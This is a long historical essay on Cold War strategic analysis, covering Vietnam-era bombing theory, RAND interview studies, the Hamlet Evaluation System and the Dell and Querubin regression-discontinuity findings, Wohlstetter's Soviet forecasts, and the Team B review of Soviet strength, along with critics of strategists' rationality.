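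Domestic politics also favoured graduated pressure. H. R. McMaster, the general and historian on whom Kort relies, argues that Johnson wanted to look moderate beside his Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, in 1964 and to protect his social programme after that. Johnson was willing to do enough to avoid losing. McMaster also criticises the Joint Chiefs, who believed that graduated pressure would fail but quarrelled among themselves and never confronted Johnson with that belief. When most of them met members of the House Armed Services Committee in July 1965, they avoided saying how much force the war would take.

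The planners' memories of the Second World War explain another part of the decision. Walt Rostow, who succeeded Bundy as national security adviser in 1966, had chosen bombing targets in Germany as a young economist. He recommended bombing North Vietnam as early as 1961, and in 1966 he cited his wartime work to argue for attacks on its oil stores. Nicholas Katzenbach, an official who opposed him, said after an angry meeting in 1967 that he finally understood the difference between them, since Rostow had been "the guy picking my targets". Katzenbach had been a navigator on a bomber that the Germans shot down, and had spent two years as a prisoner.

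Wartime experience alone can't explain the policy, because men with similar experience disagreed. George Ball and John Kenneth Galbraith had helped run the American survey of the effects of bombing Germany, and both argued that bombing would fail in Vietnam. Rostow's experience also doesn't explain why the bombing was gradual, since he wanted to expand it. At most, the memory of bombing Germany helps explain why so many officials trusted bombers. Schelling is the more likely source of the idea of using bombers to send signals, at least in McNaughton's case.

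The historian Bruce Kuklick, in *Blind Oracles* (2006), doubts that such ideas mattered much. He studied American foreign-policy intellectuals from the late 1940s to the 1970s and concluded that they mostly supplied reasons for policies that politicians had adopted on political grounds. The few who had real power, such as Henry Kissinger, understood politics and did not depend on a theory. Sent lists Kuklick among the writers who hold Schelling responsible for Vietnam, but this fits poorly with Kuklick's broader argument, because advisers who mostly justified decisions can't have caused many of them.

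Bundy's memorandum of February 1965 is good evidence for Kuklick. Bundy recommended the bombing although he thought it might well fail, partly because it would show that the United States had tried. McNaughton's percentages fit the same pattern, because a government that mainly wants to avoid humiliation can find bombing useful even if it changes nothing in Hanoi. Both men therefore had reasons to support the bombing that did not depend on coercion succeeding.

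But the documents also contain evidence of influence. In May 1964 Bundy described McNaughton's plan as striking "to hurt", and in July 1965 McNamara told Johnson that the threat of future destruction mattered more than current bombing. Officials who only wanted an excuse could have found a simpler one. These papers show that Schelling's kind of reasoning had reached the top of the government, but not that McNamara would have chosen differently without it. They also don't show that he got it from Schelling, since the idea that a threat works better than a punishment is much older than game theory. McNaughton might have cleared up some of this, but he died in a plane crash in July 1967.

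The theory probably did its damage by making it easier for Johnson to put off choosing between a much heavier war and withdrawal. Most of the Joint Chiefs offered him that choice in late 1964, and he wanted neither option. He would probably have looked for a middle course anyway, but the theory gave him a respectable explanation of how graduated pressure could succeed. That explanation was persuasive only if limited bombing could do more harm than Hanoi would accept in order to win, and American officials had little evidence about whether it could. Bundy put the chance of success between 25% and 75%, which suggests that at least one official knew how weak the evidence was.

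## Measuring the war in Vietnam

While officials in Washington argued over how much Hanoi would endure, American researchers tried to find out what was happening in South Vietnam, where most of the fighting took place. RAND interviewed prisoners and defectors, the Army counted enemy dead, and from 1967 American advisers graded the security of thousands of hamlets. Some of this information was accurate and reached the government early, but it rarely changed policy. In the last years of the war, planners used the hamlet grades to choose where to bomb, and the bombing seems to have strengthened the Viet Cong.

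### The Viet Cong Motivation and Morale project

In late 1963 Henry Rowen, one of the RAND analysts who had moved to the Pentagon, set aside money for a study of why people joined the Viet Cong. RAND gave the work to Joseph Zasloff, an academic who knew Vietnam well. He first wrote a report from Washington, where he took the usual view that Hanoi controlled the insurgency. In 1964 he went to Vietnam and, with his colleague John Donnell, began asking captured Viet Cong about their lives.

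The main history of the project is *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010) by Mai Elliott, who had worked on the project as an interviewer and translator. RAND commissioned the book, but she criticizes RAND in it. Her evidence has gaps because RAND had thrown out much of its internal correspondence and she had no clearance for classified papers, so she relied heavily on interviews with former staff.

RAND based its first report on 145 interviews with prisoners, defectors and suspects between July and December 1964. According to Martini, Brigham and colleagues (2010), in *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*, Zasloff and Donnell concluded that the core of the insurgency was men in their thirties who had lived through the war against France and believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. They also concluded that the Viet Cong were already the effective government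 in much of the countryside, and that peasants were angry about the violence, especially the air attacks. The two men saw a strong link between the use of firepower and growing support for the Viet Cong.

This evidence mattered for any plan to coerce the Viet Cong, because such a plan depended on how much they valued victory. It did not prove that Zasloff's first report was wrong about Hanoi, since a movement can take orders from outside and still have members who believe in it.

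In December 1964 and January 1965, Zasloff and Donnell briefed General Westmoreland and other commanders in Saigon, who mostly sat in silence, and then repeated the briefing in Washington. Officials therefore had the warning before the sustained bombing of the North began. McNamara and McNaughton shared much of the pessimism, according to the historian Robert Brigham, but the report offered them no alternative to escalation.

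At least one official, George Ball, used the RAND study. In his argument for withdrawal, included in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, he cited it as proof that the Viet Cong were "deeply committed". The finding was useful only to someone prepared to recommend withdrawal, as Ball was, and Johnson rejected his recommendation.

### Leon Gouré's reports

Some of RAND's managers wanted work that the government could act on. Guy Pauker ran many of RAND's research projects and had put his name to the first report with Zasloff and Donnell. He proposed studying what the Viet Cong feared instead of what made them strong. Several researchers wanted nothing to do with the new approach. Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project.

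After a few months in Vietnam, Gouré reported that air power had little effect on peasant loyalties. He said the evidence did not contain "a single case" of a Vietnamese joining the insurgency directly because bombing or shelling had hurt civilians. He thought most peasants were neutral and would cooperate with whoever controlled their area, so he believed more air power could weaken the Viet Cong and prepare for ground attacks. *Some Impressions of Viet Cong Vulnerabilities* (Goure and Thomson 1965) discusses how propaganda could exploit the strain that military operations put on the Viet Cong.

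RAND's research budget for Vietnam then rose almost overnight from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. Gouré may have believed what he wrote, but the Air Force had a clear interest in his conclusion, and the increase showed everyone at RAND what kind of findings attracted money.

His claim also rested on a weak test. People join a guerrilla movement for several reasons at once, so a researcher who counts only those who joined "directly because" of a bombing will find few. According to RAND's *Some Findings of the Viet Cong Motivation and Morale Study*, Gouré's later work relied mainly on prisoners and defectors who had come into government hands between June and December 1965. Defectors had already given up, and prisoners had reason to say what their captors wanted to hear, so both groups probably made Viet Cong morale look worse than it was. But the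 sample can't explain the whole disagreement, because Zasloff and Donnell had interviewed the same kinds of people and still found a committed enemy.

By 1968 RAND had interviewed about 2,400 defectors and prisoners. Frank Denton, another RAND analyst, found that those who had volunteered for the Viet Cong were more likely to report grievances against the government than those whom the Viet Cong had drafted by force. Common grievances included government forces killing or raping a relative. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bombing, but it makes Gouré's picture of neutral peasants harder to believe.

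Colleagues objected to Gouré's methods and findings. RAND brought in Konrad Kellen, whom Gouré was supposed to brief. In a recording played in *Saigon, 1965*, an episode of Gladwell's history podcast, Kellen says he quickly came to see Gouré as "extremely partisan". RAND eventually removed Gouré, and Kellen more or less succeeded him. The critics also published reports, and *User's Guide to the Rand Interviews in Vietnam* (Davison, 1972) lists work by Zasloff and Kellen from 1966 and 1967 alongside Gouré's. This record fits Elliott's argument in *RAND in Southeast Asia* that RAND was not simply an instrument of the military.

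It is hard to show that Gouré changed the course of the war. RAND dates his report on the effects of military operations to August 1965, five months after Rolling Thunder began, and Gladwell doubts that the project changed anything. Gouré's reports more likely helped officials defend a policy they had already chosen. The historian Marilyn Young, who reviewed Elliott's book, thought better knowledge would not have helped, because policymakers from Kennedy to Nixon already had it or could easily have found it.

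### The body count

American commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point", at which the Viet Cong would lose more people to death and defection than they could recruit. To judge their progress, commanders needed to know how many of the enemy they were killing, so the body count became one of the Army's favoured measures, along with days of large operations, ammunition fired, and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The Air Force counted sorties and tons of bombs.

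Many Viet Cong were part-time fighters who lived in their villages and looked like everyone else. A unit that killed a farmer could report a dead guerrilla, and its commander benefited from a higher body count. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined the accusation that the body count encouraged soldiers to break the rules meant to protect civilians, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in it. In a survey of generals who had commanded in Vietnam, only 19% said that troops had carefully followed those rules before the My Lai massacre became public in November 1969.

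Even an honest body count could not have shown whether the war had reached the crossover point, which also depends on the number of recruits. In *Actions Recommended for Vietnam, October 14, 1966*, McNamara (1966) told Johnson that American forces had blunted the Communists' military initiative. He put enemy losses at more than 60,000 a year, even allowing for some exaggeration. But he saw no sign that enemy morale was about to break, and he thought recruitment in the South and infiltration from the North could more than replace the dead. If he was right, the body count could rise for years without the United States getting any closer to victory.

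### How the hamlet scores worked

In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure control of the population. At first, American district advisers used their own judgement to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective method.

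The revised system started in July 1969. Advisers and their subordinates, working with South Vietnamese officials, answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy. They did not report on hamlets the Viet Cong controlled, which were about 3% of the total. A computer then turned the answers into a grade:

1. It sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and began each group by treating the five grades as equally likely.
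2. It updated those probabilities after each answer, using a table of how often hamlets of each grade would give that answer.
3. It calculated an average score for the group, with 5 points for an A and 1 for an E, and rounded it to the nearest whole number.
4. It combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade.

Suppose the answer to one question is that the Viet Cong did not attack this month. The table gives that answer a probability of 90% in an A hamlet, 70% in a B, 50% in a C, 30% in a D and 10% in an E. If the five grades were equally likely before the answer, their probabilities are now 36%, 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. With A scored as 5 and E as 1, the average is 3.8, which rounds to 4, or B.

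The probabilities in the real tables came from people's guesses. For one group of questions, the designers surveyed field officers, telling them at the start that they would help design "a Bayesian processor". The answers varied widely, so the designers dropped the extreme ones and averaged the rest. The result looked more objective than the old letter grades but still depended on opinion.

Advisers also had reason to shade their answers, because they were reporting on the progress of the same local governments they advised. David Donovan, who watched advisers collect the data during his tour, wrote in a memoir that they were overworked, handed the job to subordinates and inflated the answers over time to show progress. His experience may not have been typical, since average scores tended to fall in the later years of the war, when steadily inflated answers should have raised them.

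RAND researchers Bing West, Charlie Benoit and David Elliott doubted the scores for another reason. In studies of individual provinces, they concluded that American firepower had emptied parts of the countryside without making them secure, and had pushed the people who left into government-controlled areas. A count of people living under government control can therefore rise even if the government has won nobody over.

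### Bombing by rounded score

The computer's rounding of hamlet grades later made it possible to test whether bombing worked. Air Force planners used the grade as one factor when they assigned bombing missions in advance. If bombed hamlets have more guerrillas, the bombing may have created them, or the planners may have bombed places that already had them. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used the rounding to resolve this ambiguity, which makes most wartime statistics hard to interpret.

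A hamlet that scored 4.49 on one group of questions got a B for that group, while one that scored 4.50 got an A. Rounding could therefore give one of two practically identical hamlets a worse overall grade and a higher chance of air strikes. The computer did not save the unrounded scores, and planners never saw them. Dell and Querubin reconstructed them from data tapes and probability tables they found in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. They then compared hamlets just above and below each cutoff between grades.

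In the quarter after the computer assigned a grade, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff between grades than for hamlets just above it. The average share was 28%. Over the rest of the American war, the gap was 4.4 points and the average was 26%. "Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention" attributes most of the gap to air strikes, because it found no sign that the grade affected where ground troops went.

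Before the computer assigned the grades, the two groups of hamlets were alike in most ways, including how often the Viet Cong had attacked there since 1964. Planners never received the grades from the 1969 trial, and those grades had no effect on bombing. This makes it unlikely that a hidden difference between the hamlets explains the results.

The main estimates compare a hamlet that had no strikes with one that had the average amount up to the American withdrawal. The changes are in percentage points, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval calculated from the paper's standard errors.

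| Outcome | Sample average | Change with average bombing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Village government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Residents have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
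| Households take part in non-Communist civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

The increase in guerrilla squads is the most telling result because their members came from the village itself. It means that bombing produced new local fighters or activated existing ones, and did not just draw in units from elsewhere. Neighbouring hamlets did not become noticeably safer either, as they should have if seeing others bombed had frightened people away from the Viet Cong.

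The system also created a feedback loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score, and the lower score made further bombing more likely.

The direction of these effects is better established than their size. The rounding changed strikes by only 4.4 points, and hamlets just below a line were roughly 4.5 points more likely to have a guerrilla squad. To estimate the effect of average bombing, Dell and Querubin had to scale up the difference by a factor of about six, which assumes that each additional strike does about as much harm as the last. The intervals are wide as a result, and two of the six include or touch zero.

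The estimates also apply only to places that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. Planners would have attacked important targets regardless of grade if they had good intelligence about them, and those strikes may have worked better. The data count against Gouré's claim about the bombing of villages, but they cover 1970 to 1972, so they don't directly test what he saw in 1965. They also have no bearing on the campaign against North Vietnam.

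Most of the outcome data also come from the same advisers' reports, and an adviser might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity to justify a strike or hidden it to show that the strike had worked. However, military records and South Vietnamese opinion surveys are broadly consistent with the advisers' answers, and the effects look similar in the year after the Americans left, so misreporting is unlikely to account for all of the effects.

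Dell and Querubin found no clear effect of bombing on hamlet population, while the RAND researchers who did the province studies thought that firepower had driven people out. Both could be right, since the province studies looked at the combined effect of large military operations, and Dell and Querubin looked at the effect of somewhat more bombing on hamlets that were already being bombed.

### Enthoven's arithmetic

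Enthoven's systems analysis office had little to do with the early decisions about the war, and did not advise Johnson on whether to bomb the North or send troops in 1965. When it later analyzed the fighting, it used numbers to argue against the strategy of attrition, which aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced.

Enthoven's analysts found that the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese started most of the fights, and so could control their losses by fighting less whenever losses became too high. When Westmoreland wanted about 200,000 more troops in the spring of 1967, Enthoven told McNamara, in a memorandum later printed in the Pentagon Papers, that even on the most optimistic assumptions these troops would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week. That was only about 400 more than the enemy could replace, so destroying the enemy's forces would take ten years.

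Johnson approved a much smaller increase. Enthoven deserves only part of the credit, since McNamara had doubted the strategy for months and more troops would have been unpopular at home. Enthoven's office also studied the air war and found that more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not made in response to current intelligence, and that corps commanders had planned most of these in advance to fill a quota.

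### Numbers, measures and clients

Enthoven's memorandum is evidence that counting was not itself the mistake. He used body counts, but he compared them with the enemy's ability to replace its losses, and the comparison gave a reason not to send more troops. Gouré did his damage mostly with interviews, which are not a quantitative method. Critics of the strategists have broader objections to quantification, but these cases alone don't support giving it up.

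The choice of measure explains more. Dell and Querubin found that heavier bombing was associated with more recorded Viet Cong deaths as well as more Viet Cong activity. An officer assessing the same hamlets would have concluded that the bombing was working if he looked only at the body count, and that it was not if he looked at guerrilla squads.

The Marines, who commanded the northernmost part of South Vietnam, tracked measures such as schooling and local security, and placed small units in villages. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary with the Army's area and found fewer Viet Cong attacks on the Marines' side. In a wider area around the boundary, people under the Marines were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. The two services also differed in other ways, such as how they rotated officers, so this is weaker evidence than the bombing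 results. It suggests that what a service measured was connected to how it fought, but it doesn't show that better measures would have won the war.

A better measure would not have been enough if nobody with power wanted the answer. Zasloff and Donnell reported in time that firepower was helping the Viet Cong. RAND's budget grew only after Gouré said the opposite. The clients bear much of the blame for this project, along with the RAND managers who changed the question to suit them.

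The failure with the hamlet scores was different, because the government had good data and nobody used it to check the policy. Dell and Querubin report that simply comparing more and less heavily bombed hamlets gives results similar to their more careful method. An analyst in 1971 could have made that comparison. It would not have settled which was cause and which was effect, but it would have given him good reason to ask for a trial in which some hamlets near the line were not bombed. Robert Komer, who had directed the American pacification programme, wrote in 1970 that making full use of the hamlet data might have to be "left to the academic community", although planners were already using the scores to help decide where to bomb.

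## Team B and the dispute over Soviet strength, 1974 to 1976

While the United States was fighting in Vietnam, the Soviet Union built the large missile force that US intelligence agencies had wrongly expected in 1960. American officials then made the opposite mistake and forecast too few missiles year after year. In 1974, Albert Wohlstetter published figures showing this pattern. Two years later, critics of the agencies obtained an outside review, known as Team B, of the agencies' evidence. The review corrected some mistakes but exaggerated the threat from several Soviet weapons.

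### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

After the missile gap, many writers on arms control believed that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces, so that the United States was in effect racing against itself. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, checked whether they did. In the defense secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1971, he found 51 long-range forecasts that he could compare with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972, each with a low and a high figure.

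| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | High figure was above the true number | Average midpoint, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 2 | 77% |

The low end of the Pentagon's forecasts never exceeded the actual number, and the midpoint exceeded it only twice. The earliest ICBM forecast, made in February 1962, correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would have 350 to 650 ICBMs by mid-1967, when it had about 570. But in April 1965, when the Soviet Union had roughly 200, McNamara said he saw no sign that it wanted a force as large as the American one. By 1970 it had more than 1,250.

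Wohlstetter thought officials had overcorrected after the missile gap. These officials also believed a couple of hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and they assumed Soviet leaders agreed.

Wohlstetter's selection of forecasts is open to several objections. He started in 1962, which left out the missile gap. That was fair for refuting the claim that officials *always* overestimated, but it makes their record look more one-sided than it was. He also left out short-term forecasts, which mostly covered launchers already under construction and were off by only 2% or 3% on average. He defended this in a second article, arguing that the longer forecasts mattered more for American decisions. That is a reasonable point, but the omission hides how accurately the agencies could count launchers they could see. The 51 forecasts also come from about ten annual statements by one department,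 so they are not independent tests. A single wrong belief about Soviet aims could have produced most of the misses.

The larger problem is that US forecasts were shifting from underestimates to overestimates as he wrote. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who worked on Soviet defence industry. Excluding the oldest types, the Soviet Union had 1,308 ICBMs in 1971 and 1,397 in 1985. It had nearly stopped adding missiles and was instead putting several warheads on each one. In 1974 US agencies forecast between about 7,000 and 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Podvig's tables imply about 6,450 in 1985, below even the low forecast.

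Wohlstetter wrote that officials sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, and that neither mistake has to lead to bigger budgets. But his readers took a simpler message from the articles. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* says the articles fuelled a national debate over whether the United States was falling behind.

### Choosing the critics

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, also thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes what followed. In August 1975 the board asked President Ford to let outsiders analyse the agencies' secret data to see whether they would reach different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central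 intelligence, put this off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

Board members helped choose three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states openly that the organisers picked people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The organisers also asked the panel a one-sided question, whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed. The panel had twelve weeks and did not assess American forces.

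Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither report, sat on the panel's advisory group. In January 1976 he had argued in *Foreign Affairs* for judging the nuclear balance by what each side would have left after a first exchange. He measured this by throw weight, the load that the surviving missiles and bombers could carry. The Soviet Union did well on this measure because its missiles were large. Nobody has shown which parts of the panel's report came from Nitze, but US intelligence agencies adopted measures like his at about this time. Andrew Marshall, who had also worked on the Gaither report, briefed the panel.

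### How the panel read Soviet intentions

Pipes's panel thought the agencies relied too much on satellites and intercepted signals, which show what weapons a country has but not why it wants them. In its view, analysts filled this gap with mirror imaging. They assumed that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as suicide because they did themselves, which made their estimates too low. Herbert York blamed the same habit for making the Gaither panel's earlier missile estimate too high.

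This was a reasonable criticism, and Wohlstetter's figures support it. The panel then inferred Soviet aims from Russian history, military doctrine and the way the Communist Party ruled. It concluded that Soviet leaders sought "global Soviet hegemony", believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might within ten years feel strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly.

Almost nothing Soviet leaders did could have counted as evidence against this view. The panel admitted that the Soviet Union had backed down in confrontations with the United States, but attributed this to weakness and expected it to stop as Soviet forces grew. It believed Soviet leaders when they told their own people that socialism would triumph, but assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion when they told Westerners that nuclear war would destroy both sides. It saw their interest in arms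 control as a way to slow the Americans down. Each reading is plausible, but together they left a Soviet government with modest aims almost no way to show it.

### The submarine detector nobody had seen

American missile submarines were safe because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The agencies thought it had little chance of learning how in the next ten years. Team B disagreed. It was worried about methods that do not rely on sound, such as detecting a submarine's magnetic field or its wake, and it argued as follows:

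1. The Soviet Union badly wanted to be able to destroy American missile submarines.
2. It had been spending heavily on detection without sound since the mid-1960s.
3. American experts did not fully understand the technologies involved.
4. After so much effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand."
5. So the Soviet Union might already have deployed some systems that the Americans had not recognised, and would deploy more.

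The fourth step should have led to the opposite conclusion. The simplest explanation for not seeing a system is that the Soviet research had not worked. Even if the Soviets could have hidden a system perfectly, the failure to find one would have left the odds that it existed unchanged, not raised them.

Team B reached its conclusion by assuming that a large Soviet research effort must have succeeded, but whether it had succeeded was the question in dispute. Air Force intelligence had made a similar mistake about Soviet missile sites in 1960.

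The panel was more justified in saying that the chance of Soviet success was not zero and in asking for a review by neutral scientists. But the public record contains no sign that the Soviet Union ever learned to track American missile submarines this way. In December 1980 the agencies still calculated that American submarines and bombers, without any ICBMs, could destroy more than 70% of the Soviet economy.

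### Backfires and mobile missiles

The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber, and the agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union meant to use it only against Europe and China or also against the United States. Team B listed good evidence for the first view. The Soviet air force had few tanker aircraft, Backfire crews rarely practised refuelling, their flights were short, and the bombers did not use Arctic bases. The panel gave more weight to the refuelling probe on every Backfire it knew of, and to signs that the Soviets were working on a new tanker. It concluded that the aircraft could have both roles.

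The Team B report also forecast "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984" for the Backfire bomber. The Soviet Union had just over 20 Backfires in service when the forecast was made, and the figure usually given for 1984 is about 235. That figure leaves out aircraft that were built but had since crashed or been retired, but those losses could hardly account for the difference.

Team B also expected the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, to "continue apace", and feared that the Soviets would secretly stockpile parts to turn shorter-range missiles into ICBMs. Podvig found that the Soviet Union had planned about 260 SS-16s by 1985, so the panel was right that a substantial programme existed. But Soviet officials were dissatisfied with the missile and agreed to give it up in the SALT II arms control talks. The panel had expected those talks to restrain the Soviet Union very little.

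### Missile accuracy

One of the technical panels studied how accurately Soviet missiles could hit American missile silos. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land.

| Soviet ICBMs | US estimate before Team B | US estimate afterwards | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type with separately aimed warheads, in service from 1974–75 | 470 m | 400 m | 650–700 m |
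| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 280 m | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The agencies had already overrated the first missiles, and their estimates moved slightly further from the truth after Team B challenged them. Most of the later alarm came from the improved missiles, which the Soviet Union began testing in October 1977 and which American analysts mistook for a more advanced generation. The Soviet Union did not deploy ICBMs with an accuracy of 220 metres until 1988.

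Errors of this size matter a great deal in calculations of a first strike. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres, and the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos. The chance that one warhead destroys its silo is

1 − 0.5^((300/CEP)²)

About 140 silos survive the attack if the CEP is 250 metres, and about 460 survive if it is 400 metres. In 1981 US agencies thought a Soviet attack of this kind could destroy 75% to 80% of American silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that level in 1991.

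### Whether Soviet leaders expected to win

Team B cited the Soviet Union's civil defence programme and its bunkers for commanders as evidence that the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. A Soviet manual claimed that civil defence could limit deaths to 5–8% of the urban population.

Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the capability to win such a war. In interviews after the Cold War, senior Soviet officers also said they had not sought a first-strike capability. They had reason to present their past favourably, so the weapons programmes are better evidence.

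By 1979 the Soviet Union had put hundreds of missiles in stronger silos and was trying to build missiles that could still be launched after an attack. Team B treated this kind of protection as a sign of aggression, but by RAND's reasoning about second-strike forces, it could equally have been reassuring.

A country would want protection for either purpose, but it needs accurate warheads if it plans to destroy silos, so accuracy is better evidence of its plans. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was developing a much more accurate guided warhead, but did not put it on the missiles it deployed then. This is good evidence against a first-strike plan, though it can't show what every Soviet leader believed. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to a military industry that nobody restrained, though he does not think the build-up was harmless.

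### The case for Team B

Two senators defended the panel in the Senate committee's report. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that it made sense to choose critics, because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been wrong. He wrote that a similar review in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop complained that the agencies had spent ten years predicting that the Soviet build-up would stop, and had confined dissent to footnotes.

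Team B was also right that Soviet military spending was higher than the agencies had thought. New evidence, including a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970, had shown that it was about twice their estimate. The panel took this as proof that the Soviet Union put its military first. But the agencies had counted most of the weapons directly, so the new figure also meant that the Soviet Union was paying far more for the same weapons than they had believed.

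The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing habits such as mirror imaging and so changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes another defender, who admits that the panel made mistakes but says Russian sources have proved it right on all the key issues. Podvig's Russian sources contradict this on missile accuracy and the aim of the build-up.

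Wallop also objected that nobody could assess the quality of the estimates without judging whose were correct, which the Senate committee had decided not to do. This objection holds up well. The committee praised the technical panels for their constructive work and criticised the panel on objectives, but the technical work made the official estimate less accurate.

### Effect on the estimates and on arms control

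In December 1976 The New York Times reported that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee found this false. The agencies had asked in their 1975 estimate, before Team B existed, whether Soviet leaders wanted superiority. But the committee thought the contest had been uneven, because the agencies had sent fairly junior analysts to argue with well-known experts. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise "camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker.

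The panel's influence is easier to see in later estimates. By February 1978 the agencies were writing that the Soviet Union aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Podvig thinks Team B influenced this change, though the new missile tests would also have pushed the agencies toward this view.

Team B's effect on arms control is hard to separate from that of its allies. Opponents of SALT II, the arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, warned that Soviet missiles would be able to destroy most American ICBMs in the early 1980s, a period they called the "window of vulnerability." Many of these opponents belonged to groups such as the Committee on the Present Danger, which shared Team B's view of Soviet aims. Fear of such an attack also helped win support for the MX missile, which was meant to survive it and destroy Soviet silos. In 1983 a presidential commission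 found a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible and recommended putting the MX in existing silos, which the treaty's opponents had considered vulnerable.

A bleak estimate could also support a treaty. Representative Les Aspin argued in 1978 that the Senate should ratify an agreement because the United States would otherwise enter "a race in which we are already behind".

In 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission, a similar outside panel, concluded that several emerging missile powers could deploy ICBMs within five years. The Arms Control Association cites this conclusion as a later example of worst-case analysis.

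## Critics of the strategists' idea of rationality

From the 1960s on, critics examined what the strategists meant by thinking rationally about war, rather than how much mathematics they used. Some said that the analysis hid moral choices, others that the strategists knew too little history. More recent writers have blamed a preference for fixed rules, the habits of military organisations, and the interests of the scientists who promoted arms control. Too much mathematics can't be the main problem, because Richard Pipes's panel misjudged Soviet aims with hardly any, and Enthoven used simple arithmetic to show that attrition would not win in Vietnam.

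### Moral choices inside the numbers

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist, wrote about game theory himself, so the strategists could not say that he didn't understand it. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that a strategist makes his most important decisions before he starts to calculate, when he assigns a value and a probability to each outcome.

Suppose an analyst compares two nuclear forces. One can destroy many Soviet weapons on the ground, which would limit American losses in a war but gives both sides a reason to shoot first. The other consists only of submarines.

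| | Yearly chance of war | Deaths in a war, American and Soviet | Expected American deaths a year | Expected deaths a year on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming force | 2% | 20 million and 100 million | 400,000 | 2.4 million |
| Submarines only | 1% | 60 million and 60 million | 600,000 | 1.2 million |

An analyst will recommend the disarming force if he counts only American deaths and submarines if he counts everyone's, but he can't calculate whose deaths ought to count. His percentages for the chance of war are also unreliable, because no two nuclear-armed countries had ever fought a nuclear war and there was no record from which to estimate how often one happens. If the disarming force makes the yearly chance of war 4% instead of 2%, it becomes the worse choice for Americans too.

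Rapoport also took the prisoners' dilemma more seriously than the strategists did. When applied to an arms race, it shows two governments each building up arms out of self-interest and both ending up worse off. He thought this meant that pursuing self-interest can leave people worse off by their own standard, however carefully they calculate.

The political scientist Philip Green criticized the theorists of deterrence in *Deadly Logic* (1966), and Herman Kahn was one of his main targets. Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* included a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states", which paired 2 million American deaths with one year of economic recovery and 160 million deaths with a hundred years. The figures depended on assumptions about how people would behave after a nuclear attack. Green objected that these assumptions were political judgements, on which a systems analyst has no special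 authority.

Kahn openly listed the seven assumptions behind his table and called them optimistic. They included that "bourgeois" virtues would survive the war and that the effects he had neglected would prove unimportant. But people could easily repeat the table without the list, much as officials had repeated the 1957 missile figures without the warning that they were an upper limit.

In *Strange Stability* (2025), a history of Cold War arms control, the historian of science Benjamin Wilson finds in the word "deterrence" a hidden premise that the adversary is a criminal. He traces the word to criminology, where an English writer of the 1850s used it for the effect of punishment on would-be criminals. Senator Brien McMahon, a former head of the Justice Department's criminal division, brought it into the nuclear debate in 1951. John Foster Dulles, another lawyer, compared nuclear retaliation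 to a community's defence against burglars. Wilson argues that when American officials asked whether Soviet leaders were rational, they were largely asking whether these criminals could respond to punishment.

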